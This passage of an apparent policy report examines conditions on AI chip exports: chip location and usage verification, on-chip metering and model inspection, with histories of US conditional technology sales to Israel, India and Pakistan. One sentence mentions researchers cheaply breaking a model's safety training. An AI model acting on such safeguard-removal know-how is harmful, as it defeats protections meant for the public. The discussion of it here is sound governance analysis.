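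The requirements are in the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. In early December 2026 Congress was still considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signal delay, periodic audits at the buyer's site or another method. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them, much as the smuggler in Malaysia did.

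The bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, part of a campaign for the bill. This limit may be the most important provision for importing states. An Indian data centre's chips would have to report their approximate location, but the law would not make them depend on American permission to keep running. This would meet part of the importers' objection to chips that report on themselves, although Congress could amend the law later.

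### Who is using the chips

Checking a chip's location by measuring signal delay does not show whether its user is someone the supplier would have refused. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, with the same signal delay in both cases.

Data centres can ask customers for identification and find out who owns their companies, as banks do. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) thinks exporters could do this well with software that searches company filings for hidden links. But these checks work best before a sale and cannot monitor what happens afterwards. CNAS estimates that smugglers can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the government's list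 of restricted companies.

Customers can also divide their orders. The November 2026 rule requires a licence once a data centre provides restricted customers with computing power equal to about 760 H100 chips. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres would have 14,000 chips without taking any data centre over the threshold. Each operator might know its own customer, but somebody would have to combine the operators' records to see the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats such coordination between providers as the hard part of identity checks.

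As a compromise, providers could count the chip-hours each customer uses (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit. They would not need to look at the customer's code or data. If providers in several countries pooled these counts, customers would find it much harder to evade the limit by splitting their orders, but competing companies and governments may not want to share customer lists.

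The November rule relies on data centres to check their customers, but BIS has not said how it will measure whether these checks work, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Counting refused customers would not be enough, because the most dangerous customers are the ones who pass the checks.

### What the chips are computing

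In 1994, the United States argued at length over whether it could check how exported computers were used, when it approved a group of powerful computers for Israeli universities. The two largest, from Cray Research and IBM, cost about $2 million each and were rated at 5,225 and 6,796 MTOPS. The Cray would serve a network linking several universities. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that monitors the spread of weapons, cites a 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study that connected some of the universities to nuclear and missile research.

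Cray and American officials relied on a security plan under which Cray's staff would have access to the machine at all times, although they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it. Committees would oversee Israel's promise not to misuse it. According to a Cray spokesman, the US government would learn of any large, suspicious calculation and could ask Israel for a copy of it. India had accepted strict conditions on an earlier Cray in New Delhi, but that machine did not serve a network of universities.

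One American official who opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". He thought that safeguards could not work with so many users and that skilled scientists would get around them. Israel could also use the machine to design aircraft, and airflow calculations for an aircraft would be nearly impossible to tell from those for a missile. Even if an expert suspected missile work, the evidence might be too weak to support a diplomatic protest.

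The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray but opposed the smaller computers, because it thought weapons scientists would be less likely to be caught using a machine in their own laboratory. AI raises the same problem, because a small private cluster may lack the records that a large shared data centre keeps and the staff who might notice something odd there.

The United States approved a second sale to Israel even though it could not check how the computer would be used. In 1995 experts from five agencies rejected the sale of a Cray rated at 2,625 MTOPS because it would go to a secret military site that American staff could not enter. Washington then raised its threshold for supercomputers, so the machine no longer needed a security plan, and officials approved it while the site was still closed to inspectors, according to Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for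 Secret Military Site*.

Modern data centres produce far more information about how people use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting AI computation and rates how close each is to practical use. The table gives its ratings for five monitoring methods.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
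|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Ready now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Identifying types of work | Whether a job looks like AI training | Ready where operators cooperate | Little testing against disguised jobs |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | Customers can split their orders |
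| Power monitoring | Large amounts of sustained computing | Ready for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has done | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Billing records are more useful than they may sound. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, but in practice developers might use 40 percent of that. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model, would then take 100,000 chips about 29 days:

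10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds.

That is about 70 million chip-hours. A customer billed for one million chip-hours did not train a frontier model in that data centre, and an inspector could establish this without seeing the model. This check requires accurate records, though, and a government that owns the data centre might not bill itself.

Software can also estimate what kind of job is running from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, such software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software was right about 95 percent of each kind, it would flag 19 of the training runs but also 49 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Inspectors could tolerate that many false alarms if they had a way to investigate further. But nobody has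 systematically tested how well the software works when people disguise what they are running.

Metering on the chip would be harder to evade, because the count would come from the processor itself. In one proposed design, thousands of small security circuits each check that the chip still has permission to compute. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it inspects everything entering or leaving the AI chip. This single processor would be easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but it would create a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them.

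*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work began in 2027, metering would therefore become useful between about 2032 and 2035. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 300-fold in five and a half years, the shortest time the estimate allows. Most chips that middle powers have already bought would lack the meters. The study finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature.

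A supplier could reduce the need for monitoring by limiting what the chips can do. CNAS describes chips that communicate at high speed only within a group of a certain size. A country could then run models for its hospitals on thousands of these chips, but it would struggle to combine them all to train a frontier model. Methods for spreading training across poorly connected chips would weaken this limit, and an importer with AI ambitions of its own would probably resent it.

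None of these methods would catch a small but dangerous change to an existing model. No meter or electricity bill would have revealed the experiment that Gomes cites, in which researchers cheaply broke a model's safety training. The content of a job can also matter more than its size. A developer training a model on genetic data might be working on vaccines or on something harmful, and the chips would perform very similar operations either way. Telling aircraft calculations from missile calculations on the Israeli machine posed the same difficulty.

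### Evidence of safe development

To judge whether a developer worked safely, an inspector would need to examine both the model and the organisation behind it. Tests can show that a model will give instructions for making a weapon. A refusal is less conclusive, because a different request might get round it, or the developer might have submitted a safer version than the one it uses. The inspector would therefore also want the training records and the results of earlier tests, including failures. These would show which dangers the developer looked for and what it did when it found one.

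Documents can also be incomplete or written to satisfy the inspector. Staff may know things the documents leave out, such as that a manager overruled a warning, or that the team had two days for a test that should have taken a month. They would speak freely only if their employer was not present and they did not fear losing their jobs. A government that promised this kind of access would have to protect staff even when what they revealed embarrassed the government.

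If the condition requires the importing state to have a working AI regulator, the inspector also has to judge a government office. The audits of BIS illustrate the work involved. In the audit on Russia and Belarus, auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks, along with their supervisors, and examined 157 files, 111 of which lacked shipping records or other evidence. BIS had a written guide for choosing risky shipments, but most of the specialists did not know about it or did not use it.

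The audit took about two years, and the auditors had a legal right to see the files. After a similar audit in 2020, BIS had agreed to write proper procedures, but the guides it produced mainly explained how to enter data into a computer system. A foreign inspector who only read the documents might have thought the problem was solved. If this can happen in an established American agency audited by its own government, it could easily happen in a new AI regulator that a ministry set up to obtain chips.

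An inspector could do better by starting from the chip records, which would show which customers had used enough compute to train a large model. The inspector could pick a few at random, ask the regulator for its file on each, and repeat some of the tests. A missing file would be strong evidence that the regulator was not doing its job. This method would work best where operators reported their customers honestly.

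The importing state would have to reveal a great deal. Its developers might have to let outsiders test unreleased models and see their data sources, and the test results would describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The regulator's files would reveal disputes between ministries and companies. Military uses would be the most sensitive, and a state would probably insist on excluding them, as Israel did with its secret site. If the inspectors were American, the importer would be revealing all this to a government whose companies compete with the importer's own.

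Inspectors could avoid some of this exposure by running their tests inside the developer's building and leaving with only the results. CNAS thinks secure chips could one day report how much compute or what type of data a developer used, without disclosing the data or the code. Such reports would confirm a few facts about training, but people would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough.

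Checking is easier in a country that only runs models from elsewhere. If its hospitals use an open-weight model, an inspector can download the same model and test it at home. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, would then show whether the hospitals' copy is identical. The inspector would still have to check how the hospitals use the model and whether they report its mistakes, but the country would have no training secrets to protect.

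## How India responded to conditional technology

For half a century, foreign suppliers have attached conditions to the reactor fuel, computers and rocket engines India buys from them. India mostly kept its promises about individual imported machines, but refused to make promises that would have opened its own programmes to foreigners. When a supplier cut it off, India bought elsewhere, built its own, or waited until the supplier wanted something from it.

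### Fuel for Tarapur

The Tarapur power station, on the coast north of Mumbai, has two American-built reactors that began operating in 1969. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all their enriched uranium for thirty years. In return, India would use only American fuel there, let international inspectors check it, and ask for American consent before reprocessing it. *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of US Senate hearings, describes these terms.

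In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which ran with American heavy water. Congress responded with the 1978 law that required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities after a two-year grace period. *Breach of an agreement*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, argued that the United States had in effect cancelled the 1963 deal by adding this condition partway through.

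India refused to open all its facilities until every other state, including the nuclear powers, did the same. It could refuse because the United States had supplied very little of India's nuclear programme. *U.S.-India safeguards dispute* counted 15 major Indian facilities in operation or under construction. Tarapur was the only American one, and international safeguards did not cover 12 of the others.

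The Tarapur power station was more vulnerable. An ambassador warned American officials that holding up a single fuel licence could cause blackouts in Gujarat, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In October 1980 an Indian minister complained that late shipments had kept the station below full capacity, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* (Muskie, 1980).

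By then India had some leverage, because Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. India said that if American deliveries stopped, it would no longer be bound by its promises about that fuel. Henry Rowen of Stanford University told the Senate that the plutonium was "a kind of hostage" and compared India's position to blackmail. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the United States would lose its veto over the used fuel if it refused to send more, and that the Soviet Union might replace it as supplier.

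President Carter approved a shipment of about 38 tons of uranium fuel. The House of Representatives voted to block it, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46, according to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*. American deliveries then stopped anyway because India still would not accept full inspection. US law prevented the Reagan administration from selling the fuel, so in 1982 the administration proposed that France supply it.

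Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that France also began to demand full inspection in 1993, and that Indian engineers made plans to run Tarapur partly on plutonium from its used fuel. China sent fuel in 1995 and Russia in 2001, over American objections, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. India never had to accept full inspection to keep the station running, because some supplier was always willing to sell fuel without it.

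The narrower conditions worked better. Christopher testified in 1980 that the American fuel was under safeguards, that India had not reprocessed it, and that India had met its other obligations under the agreement. Meanwhile, the weapons programme continued in facilities that inspectors could not enter. The Wisconsin Project reports that India smuggled in heavy water during the 1980s for reactors that made weapons plutonium. India tested five nuclear devices in 1998.

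India would very probably have built the bomb even if the American fuel had kept coming. It had started extracting plutonium in 1964 and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, long before anyone threatened Tarapur's fuel supply. India was also already mining uranium and making heavy water in the 1960s, so the cut-off did not start its domestic nuclear industry. The wider nuclear embargo did hold back its civilian programme, as the uranium shortage of the 2000s showed. The main lasting effect of the Tarapur dispute was that Indian governments stopped trusting promises of supply.

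### The Cray that India bought

India bought an American supercomputer, though not the one it wanted. A popular story leaves this out and holds that the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer, so India built its own. In November 1987 a minister told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that Washington would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the more powerful X-MP/24. He said the two models had identical processors and technology. The X-MP/14 had less capacity, with one processor instead of two.

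India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. American officials worried that India might use it to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. At first they reportedly wanted Americans to operate the machine and carry out surprise inspections. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty and showed interest in a Japanese model. By December 1986 Washington had reportedly dropped both demands.

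The controls that India finally accepted were still strict. According to *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a set of slides by the Indian defence science official Siddhartha (1996), the Cray arrived at a weather centre in New Delhi in 1988, and American officials watched on site to see that India kept to the terms. The machine stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. Because its officials were on site, the United States had little need for surprise inspections.

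These controls did turn people away. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). Cray cited the episode as evidence that the safeguards worked. It is good evidence that they stopped users who openly said what they wanted the computer for, but weaker evidence that they would have stopped a weapons designer who described the work as weather research.

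A later sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and American officials then argued for two years about how to keep it from being diverted to weapons work. India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then the computer was out of date and Cray could not find another buyer, so the company used it to test spare parts.

India was also building its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers to work together on one problem. Its PARAM machine took three years to develop and cost $10 million, the same as the Cray for Bangalore. Each PARAM sold for about $350,000. Auerbach reports that the latest model in 1993 was 28 times more powerful than the Bangalore Cray, though far less powerful than Cray's best.

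The comparison overstates PARAM's performance, because a parallel computer reaches its full speed only if a programmer can divide the problem among all its processors. When Indian institutions moved weather-forecasting programs from the Cray to PARAM and two other domestic machines, a former C-DAC engineer who now worked for Cray's parent company said that PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both men had a commercial interest, but Martin and Raghuram, in a neutral description, also say that buyers had to tailor their own programs.

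The American restrictions probably sped up PARAM without being its only cause. Siddhartha's own timeline shows that the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore already had a parallel computing project in 1986, two years before the Cray arrived. Engineers in several other countries were also linking cheap processors. Even without the restrictions, India would probably have built parallel computers, but with less money and fewer institutions. The dispute gave politicians a reason to fund the work, and gave laboratories that could not use an imported machine a reason to want the results.

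Both sides of the American debate cited PARAM as evidence for their position. A Cray official said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project answered that India's need to build its own computer proved the policy right, since being able to make a pistol does not entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. The official judged the policy by lost sales, while Milhollin judged it by how much it delayed weapons work. That delay may have been small. Siddhartha cites a 1990 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, which concluded that nuclear weapons designers did not need supercomputers.

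India kept importing high-end computers after it built PARAM. Washington relaxed its controls in 1995. Siddhartha credits India's progress, quoting the missile scientist Abdul Kalam that "strength respects strength", but the United States was loosening computer controls for most of the world at the time, largely under pressure from its own industry. *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors*, by Ahmed and Mazumdar, reports that India had more than 500 high-end American systems by February 1998. Even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computers, was planning to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs. The domestic programme gave India a usable substitute and some bargaining power, but Indian users still preferred imported machines once they could get them.

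### Rocket engines from Russia

India had no comparable shortcut with cryogenic rocket engines, which burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. These engines give more thrust for each kilogram of fuel than other chemical engines, so a rocket with one in its upper stage can put heavier communications satellites into high orbits. They are very hard to build because the hydrogen has to stay at about minus 253 degrees Celsius while pumps push it into a combustion chamber at several thousand degrees.

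In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines, and the technology to make them, from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency. The United States objected that the deal broke international guidelines on missile exports, which make no exception for space agencies. India replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch and it soon boils away. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations.

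The sanctions targeted both India, the buyer, and Russia, the seller. Russia wanted to take part in the international space station and to launch satellites for American customers, so in 1993 it agreed to withhold the technology. India eventually received seven finished engine stages without the know-how to copy them.

ISRO began developing its own cryogenic engine in 1994. Its new launcher first flew in 2001, using one of the Russian stages. The first flight with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the first success came in January 2014. Losing the technology transfer probably delayed India by many years, though nobody can say how soon it would have succeeded with Russian help. The finished Russian stages limited the harm by letting ISRO fly the rest of the rocket while it worked on the engine.

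The missile programme that worried Washington used other kinds of engines and continued. In May 1992, the month of the sanctions, India launched its Agni missile for the second time, and by 1999 its defence research chief was saying a newer version could carry a nuclear warhead. The restriction therefore delayed a satellite launcher considerably but had little visible effect on missiles. A supplier that judges AI chips only by what they could theoretically do may get the same result, for instance by withholding chips from hospitals while a military laboratory works with the few it already has.

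C-DAC could build PARAM by buying ordinary processors and concentrating on how to connect them, while ISRO had to teach itself the metallurgy, pumps and ignition for its rocket engine through years of failed tests. Making an advanced AI chip is much more like building the engine, because ordinary processors are a poor substitute.

### The nuclear agreement of 2005 to 2008

By 2005 India's civilian reactors were running short of uranium. Nearly all of them, apart from imported reactors under safeguards, depended on domestic mines because nuclear exporters would not sell to a country that refused full inspection. The Arms Control Association's *Wrong Ends, Means, and Needs* estimated that India produced less than 300 tons of uranium a year, while its power reactors needed nearly 400 and its weapons reactors another 30 to 35. "The truth is we were desperate," an Indian official told the BBC.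 In May 2008 the head of the state nuclear power company said reactors were running at 48 percent because they lacked fuel, according to the Asian Age's *SOS on uranium fuel supply* (2008).

The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly to balance China. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a bargain. Washington would reopen nuclear trade, and India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open only the civilian ones to inspectors. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs in 2006, sets out the Indian terms.

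| Subject | What India accepted | What India refused |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 | Safeguards on the other eight |
| Future reactors | Safeguards on all civilian ones | Any foreign say in which ones are civilian |
| Breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they use | Safeguards on future civilian ones | Safeguards on the two at Kalpakkam |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant during certain periods of work | Safeguards on plants for the weapons programme |
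| Weapons | Continuing its voluntary pause in testing | A legal ban on tests, or a limit on the arsenal |
| Exports | Following the nuclear and missile suppliers' rules | Joining the non-proliferation treaty |

India already did much of what the left-hand column describes. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and its 2003 nuclear doctrine promised strict export controls and a continued pause in testing. It passed a law on weapons-related exports in May 2005, two months before the agreement. Of the 14 reactors, inspectors already visited four, and two more were Russian-designed reactors under construction that would have come with safeguards anyway. The real addition was the other eight, which were Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each.

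India did carry out its commitment on reactors. It was due to have all eight under safeguards by the end of 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power* (2014). It also ratified an additional protocol, which normally gives inspectors much more information about a country's nuclear work. The standard version has 30 reporting obligations, but India appears to have accepted only one new one, on its exports of uranium and thorium. The commitment to safeguard a set number of reactors, which anyone could count, thus held up better than the commitment to a protocol whose content India could negotiate later.

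India also preferred to close some facilities rather than open them to inspectors. Singh (2006), in *Statement regarding the discussion on Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation with the United*, told parliament that India would shut the old Canadian reactor and move another reactor's French fuel, so that inspectors would not have to enter the high-security research centre that housed both reactors. He also assured members that the weapons programme would not be capped.

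The agreement may even have helped that programme. The Arms Control Association warned that if India fuelled its civilian reactors with imported uranium, it could use more of its own for bombs. On the Association's figures, the eight newly inspected reactors would use about

400 × (1,760 ÷ 2,990) ≈ 235 tons

of uranium a year, which Indian mines would no longer have to supply. The eight reactors that stayed outside safeguards, with a capacity of 2,350 megawatts, would need about 315 tons, so at 2005 levels of production the mines would still have had nothing to spare. The risk would grow as India opened new mines. Imported AI chips could have a similar effect. If a government runs its hospitals on an inspected foreign cluster, it can give its uninspected chips to the military.

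Tarapur shaped the agreement more than any other experience. Singh cited the interrupted fuel supply there as the reason for demanding guarantees. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover any disruption over the reactors' lifetime. If supplies failed anyway, Washington would call together other suppliers, including Russia and France, to restore them. India promised permanent safeguards on its civilian facilities, but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped.

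India thus required its suppliers to give up much of their leverage as a condition of the agreement. In the simple model of compliance, a large reserve raises the value of the buyer's outside option (O), while a promise to find other suppliers lowers the chance of an effective cut-off (s). An AI importer that remembered the order of June 2026 could reasonably ask for similar protections, such as a stock of spare chips or a ban on remote shutdown. The supplier would then have to rely on the importer's own interest in keeping the agreement.

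American critics saw the weakness of the inspections early. The Congressional Research Service (2006) pointed out that only comprehensive safeguards gave enough assurance under both US law and international practice, and that the administration was asking Congress to accept less. Congress approved the agreement by wide margins in 2008, after the nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the exemption does not directly specify what would happen if India conducted another nuclear test.

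The United States persuaded other countries to reopen nuclear trade with India but could not reserve the market for its own companies, and other countries made the first sales. Russia signed a $700 million fuel contract in February 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian industry celebrates at home and away*, and the French company Areva supplied 300 tons of uranium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that American companies had not begun nuclear trade with India by June 2012, mainly because a 2010 Indian law made suppliers partly liable for accidents.

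The conditions changed India's conduct at eight reactors and perhaps its diplomacy. In September 2005 India surprised many observers by voting with the United States against Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency, after American lawmakers and officials had made clear that the deal depended on it. The agreement probably reinforced India's earlier decision not to test nuclear weapons. The Wisconsin Project cites reports that Indian weapons scientists asked in late 2002 for permission to test three devices, and India did not test. After 2008 a test would also have put its new fuel contracts at risk.

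Thirty years of restrictions had brought India into negotiations, and supporters of conditional access can fairly cite that as evidence for their view. But India had also built a nuclear arsenal in that time, and the United States settled for much less than it had demanded in 1978.

### India and AI chips

Indians disagreed about whether the Diffusion Rule's basic limit of about 50,000 chips mattered. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) reported that the limit would not affect the government's planned public computing facility, which would have 10,000 chips. By April, participants in a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) mostly thought the rule would hold back American companies' data centres in India. An executive from an American chip company expected Indian demand to pass 50,000 chips soon.

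An Indian company that met American security conditions could also have obtained an allowance separate from the limit, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips in 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025). The 2027 allowance would have been more than three times the size of xAI's Colossus, then the largest public AI cluster.

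India fared better than its neighbours under the rule of November 2026. IANS's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that India is not among the five countries that need new licences. An Indian pharmaceutical company had, however, appeared in earlier reports of chips diverted to Russia. Indian data centres still face the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies, but this changes little for India, which has restricted Chinese investment and apps since a deadly border clash in 2020. If few Chinese companies rent Indian chips, Washington will find India compliant, mainly because of India's existing restrictions rather than the US rule.

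The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 103 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), pays private data centres to rent computing power cheaply to researchers and start-ups. By late 2025 the programme reported about 38,000 chips, nearly four times as many as originally planned. This funding has made computing cheaper for Indian users, but most of the chips came from American companies, so it has not made the country less dependent on imports.

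Domestic chips will take much longer. Since 2021, India has offered 760 billion rupees in subsidies for a semiconductor industry. Its most ambitious factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, is designed for 28-nanometre and older processes, several generations behind those used for advanced AI chips. C-DAC, the developer of PARAM, is designing a more modern server processor, but a foreign factory would have to make it. India has many excellent chip designers, many of whom work for American companies, so it could plausibly design a competitive AI chip within a few years. But it would still depend on Taiwan to manufacture the chip, and therefore on American export rules.

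India has taken steps on AI safety without its access to chips depending on them. In January 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute, a network of universities and research bodies that develops tests and technical tools but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and they advise against a separate AI law for now. A supplier that wanted safety commitments from India could therefore build on existing work, for example by asking the government to give the institute legal powers. However, Indian ministers have deliberately chosen light regulation and would probably see this request as interference.

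In February 2025 the United States and India launched a technology partnership called TRUST, whose aims include building American-backed AI infrastructure in India. In a February 2026 framework for a trade agreement, the two governments promised more trade in AI chips and other data-centre goods, and India joined Pax Silica the same month. None of the published terms requires India to test AI models or regulate their developers. They tie India more closely to American suppliers, which is why the order of June 2026 alarmed Indian officials enough to start building alternatives.

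If a supplier proposed safety conditions, India would probably bargain as it did over nuclear technology. It might well let inspectors into a named data centre that used imported chips, particularly if it badly needed more of them. It would probably exclude military computing, insist on deciding for itself which data centres were civilian, and demand a guarantee that supplies would not be cut off again. A condition covering every Indian developer, including those using domestic or older chips, would resemble the American law of 1978, which India resisted for thirty years until the suppliers changed their rule.

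## How Pakistan responded to conditional technology

For most of the 1980s the United States could see that Pakistan was breaking its nuclear promises, and it went on supplying aid and fighter aircraft. In the simple model of compliance, suppose the supplier is certain to detect a breach (d = 1), while complying still costs the buyer 1 and a cut-off still costs it 4. The buyer then keeps its word only if

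s > 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25,

where s is the chance that the supplier punishes a breach. Pakistan's leaders had good reason to think the chance was lower than that while Washington needed them for a war in Afghanistan.

### Aid cut-offs before the Afghan war

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, after the country lost a war with India. The next year his government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, which would have given Pakistan plutonium. The plant became Washington's main concern, according to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). In April 1977 Warren Christopher, then acting secretary of state, suggested offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid and guaranteed reactor fuel if he gave up the plant. President Carter doubted much of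 the package. The Pakistani army overthrew Bhutto that July. Carter also withheld 110 A-7 fighter-bombers, and in August 1978 France cancelled the plant sale under American pressure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and Pakistan at the Crossroads*.

By then Pakistan no longer needed the French plant. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge designs from the enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands, and his network was buying the parts in Europe. American analysts had watched almost entirely for plutonium, because they thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could build a secret centrifuge plant without their noticing. British customs officials noticed suspicious purchases in 1978 but acted too late to stop the sale of inverters, which supply the current that drives centrifuges. Pakistan soon learned to make its own inverters.

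The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that acquired enrichment technology for weapons, and the Glenn Amendment did much the same for reprocessing. In June 1977 State Department officials wrote a memo that confused the two laws and argued that the restrictions did not yet apply, because the United States was still trying to talk Pakistan out of the French plant. Christopher questioned whether they were asking Congress for "forbearance" or for "trouble". By early 1979 officials admitted that the centrifuge purchases raised a serious question under the Symington Amendment. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, they also agreed that ending aid would not help stop the programme.

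In April 1979 the United States suspended all aid to Pakistan except food, because the law left it little choice. The suspension had no visible effect on the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, which American intelligence believed had already started up. Ambassador Gerard Smith asked the British, French, Dutch and West German governments to take a harder line, but found "little enthusiasm".

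Miller found that threats of sanctions deter governments mainly before they start a weapons programme, which helps to explain the failure. Bhutto had decided to pursue nuclear weapons four years before Congress passed the first of the two laws.

### What Washington knew during the war

About two weeks after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, US defence secretary Harold Brown told Deng Xiaoping in Beijing that Washington would set aside the issue of Pakistan's nuclear programme "for the time being", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. President Carter offered Pakistan $400 million, which its military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". President Reagan offered much more. In 1981 he obtained a waiver of the Symington Amendment from Congress and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters.

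Under the waiver, aid would stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. Reagan also gave Zia a private list of "red lines", which included assembling a weapon, reprocessing without safeguards and passing sensitive technology to others.

Declassified records leave little doubt that senior US officials knew what Zia was doing. In June 1981 State Department analysts judged that Pakistan could probably build a workable device, but that Kahuta would not produce enough material for a test before 1983. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Zia that the United States had proof Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia said the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters wondered whether Zia was the most "superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. That December Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to Reagan that there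 was "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

In 1984 the Reagan administration tried to draw a clearer line, at five percent uranium enrichment. Uranium enriched to about that level is suitable for power reactors but not for bombs, and Zia had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not go higher. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that officials disagreed about what to threaten if it did. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, and warned that vaguer language would lead Zia to expect no penalty. In his letter of 12 September, Reagan told Zia only that enrichment above five percent would have the same implications as crossing the other lines. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a bomb, but did not mention the five percent limit.

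The administration had another chance to show it was serious in the summer of 1984, when customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain, he was only deported. An official at Adelman's agency conceded that the State Department may have avoided pushing harder because it feared upsetting relations with Pakistan.

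### A certificate every year

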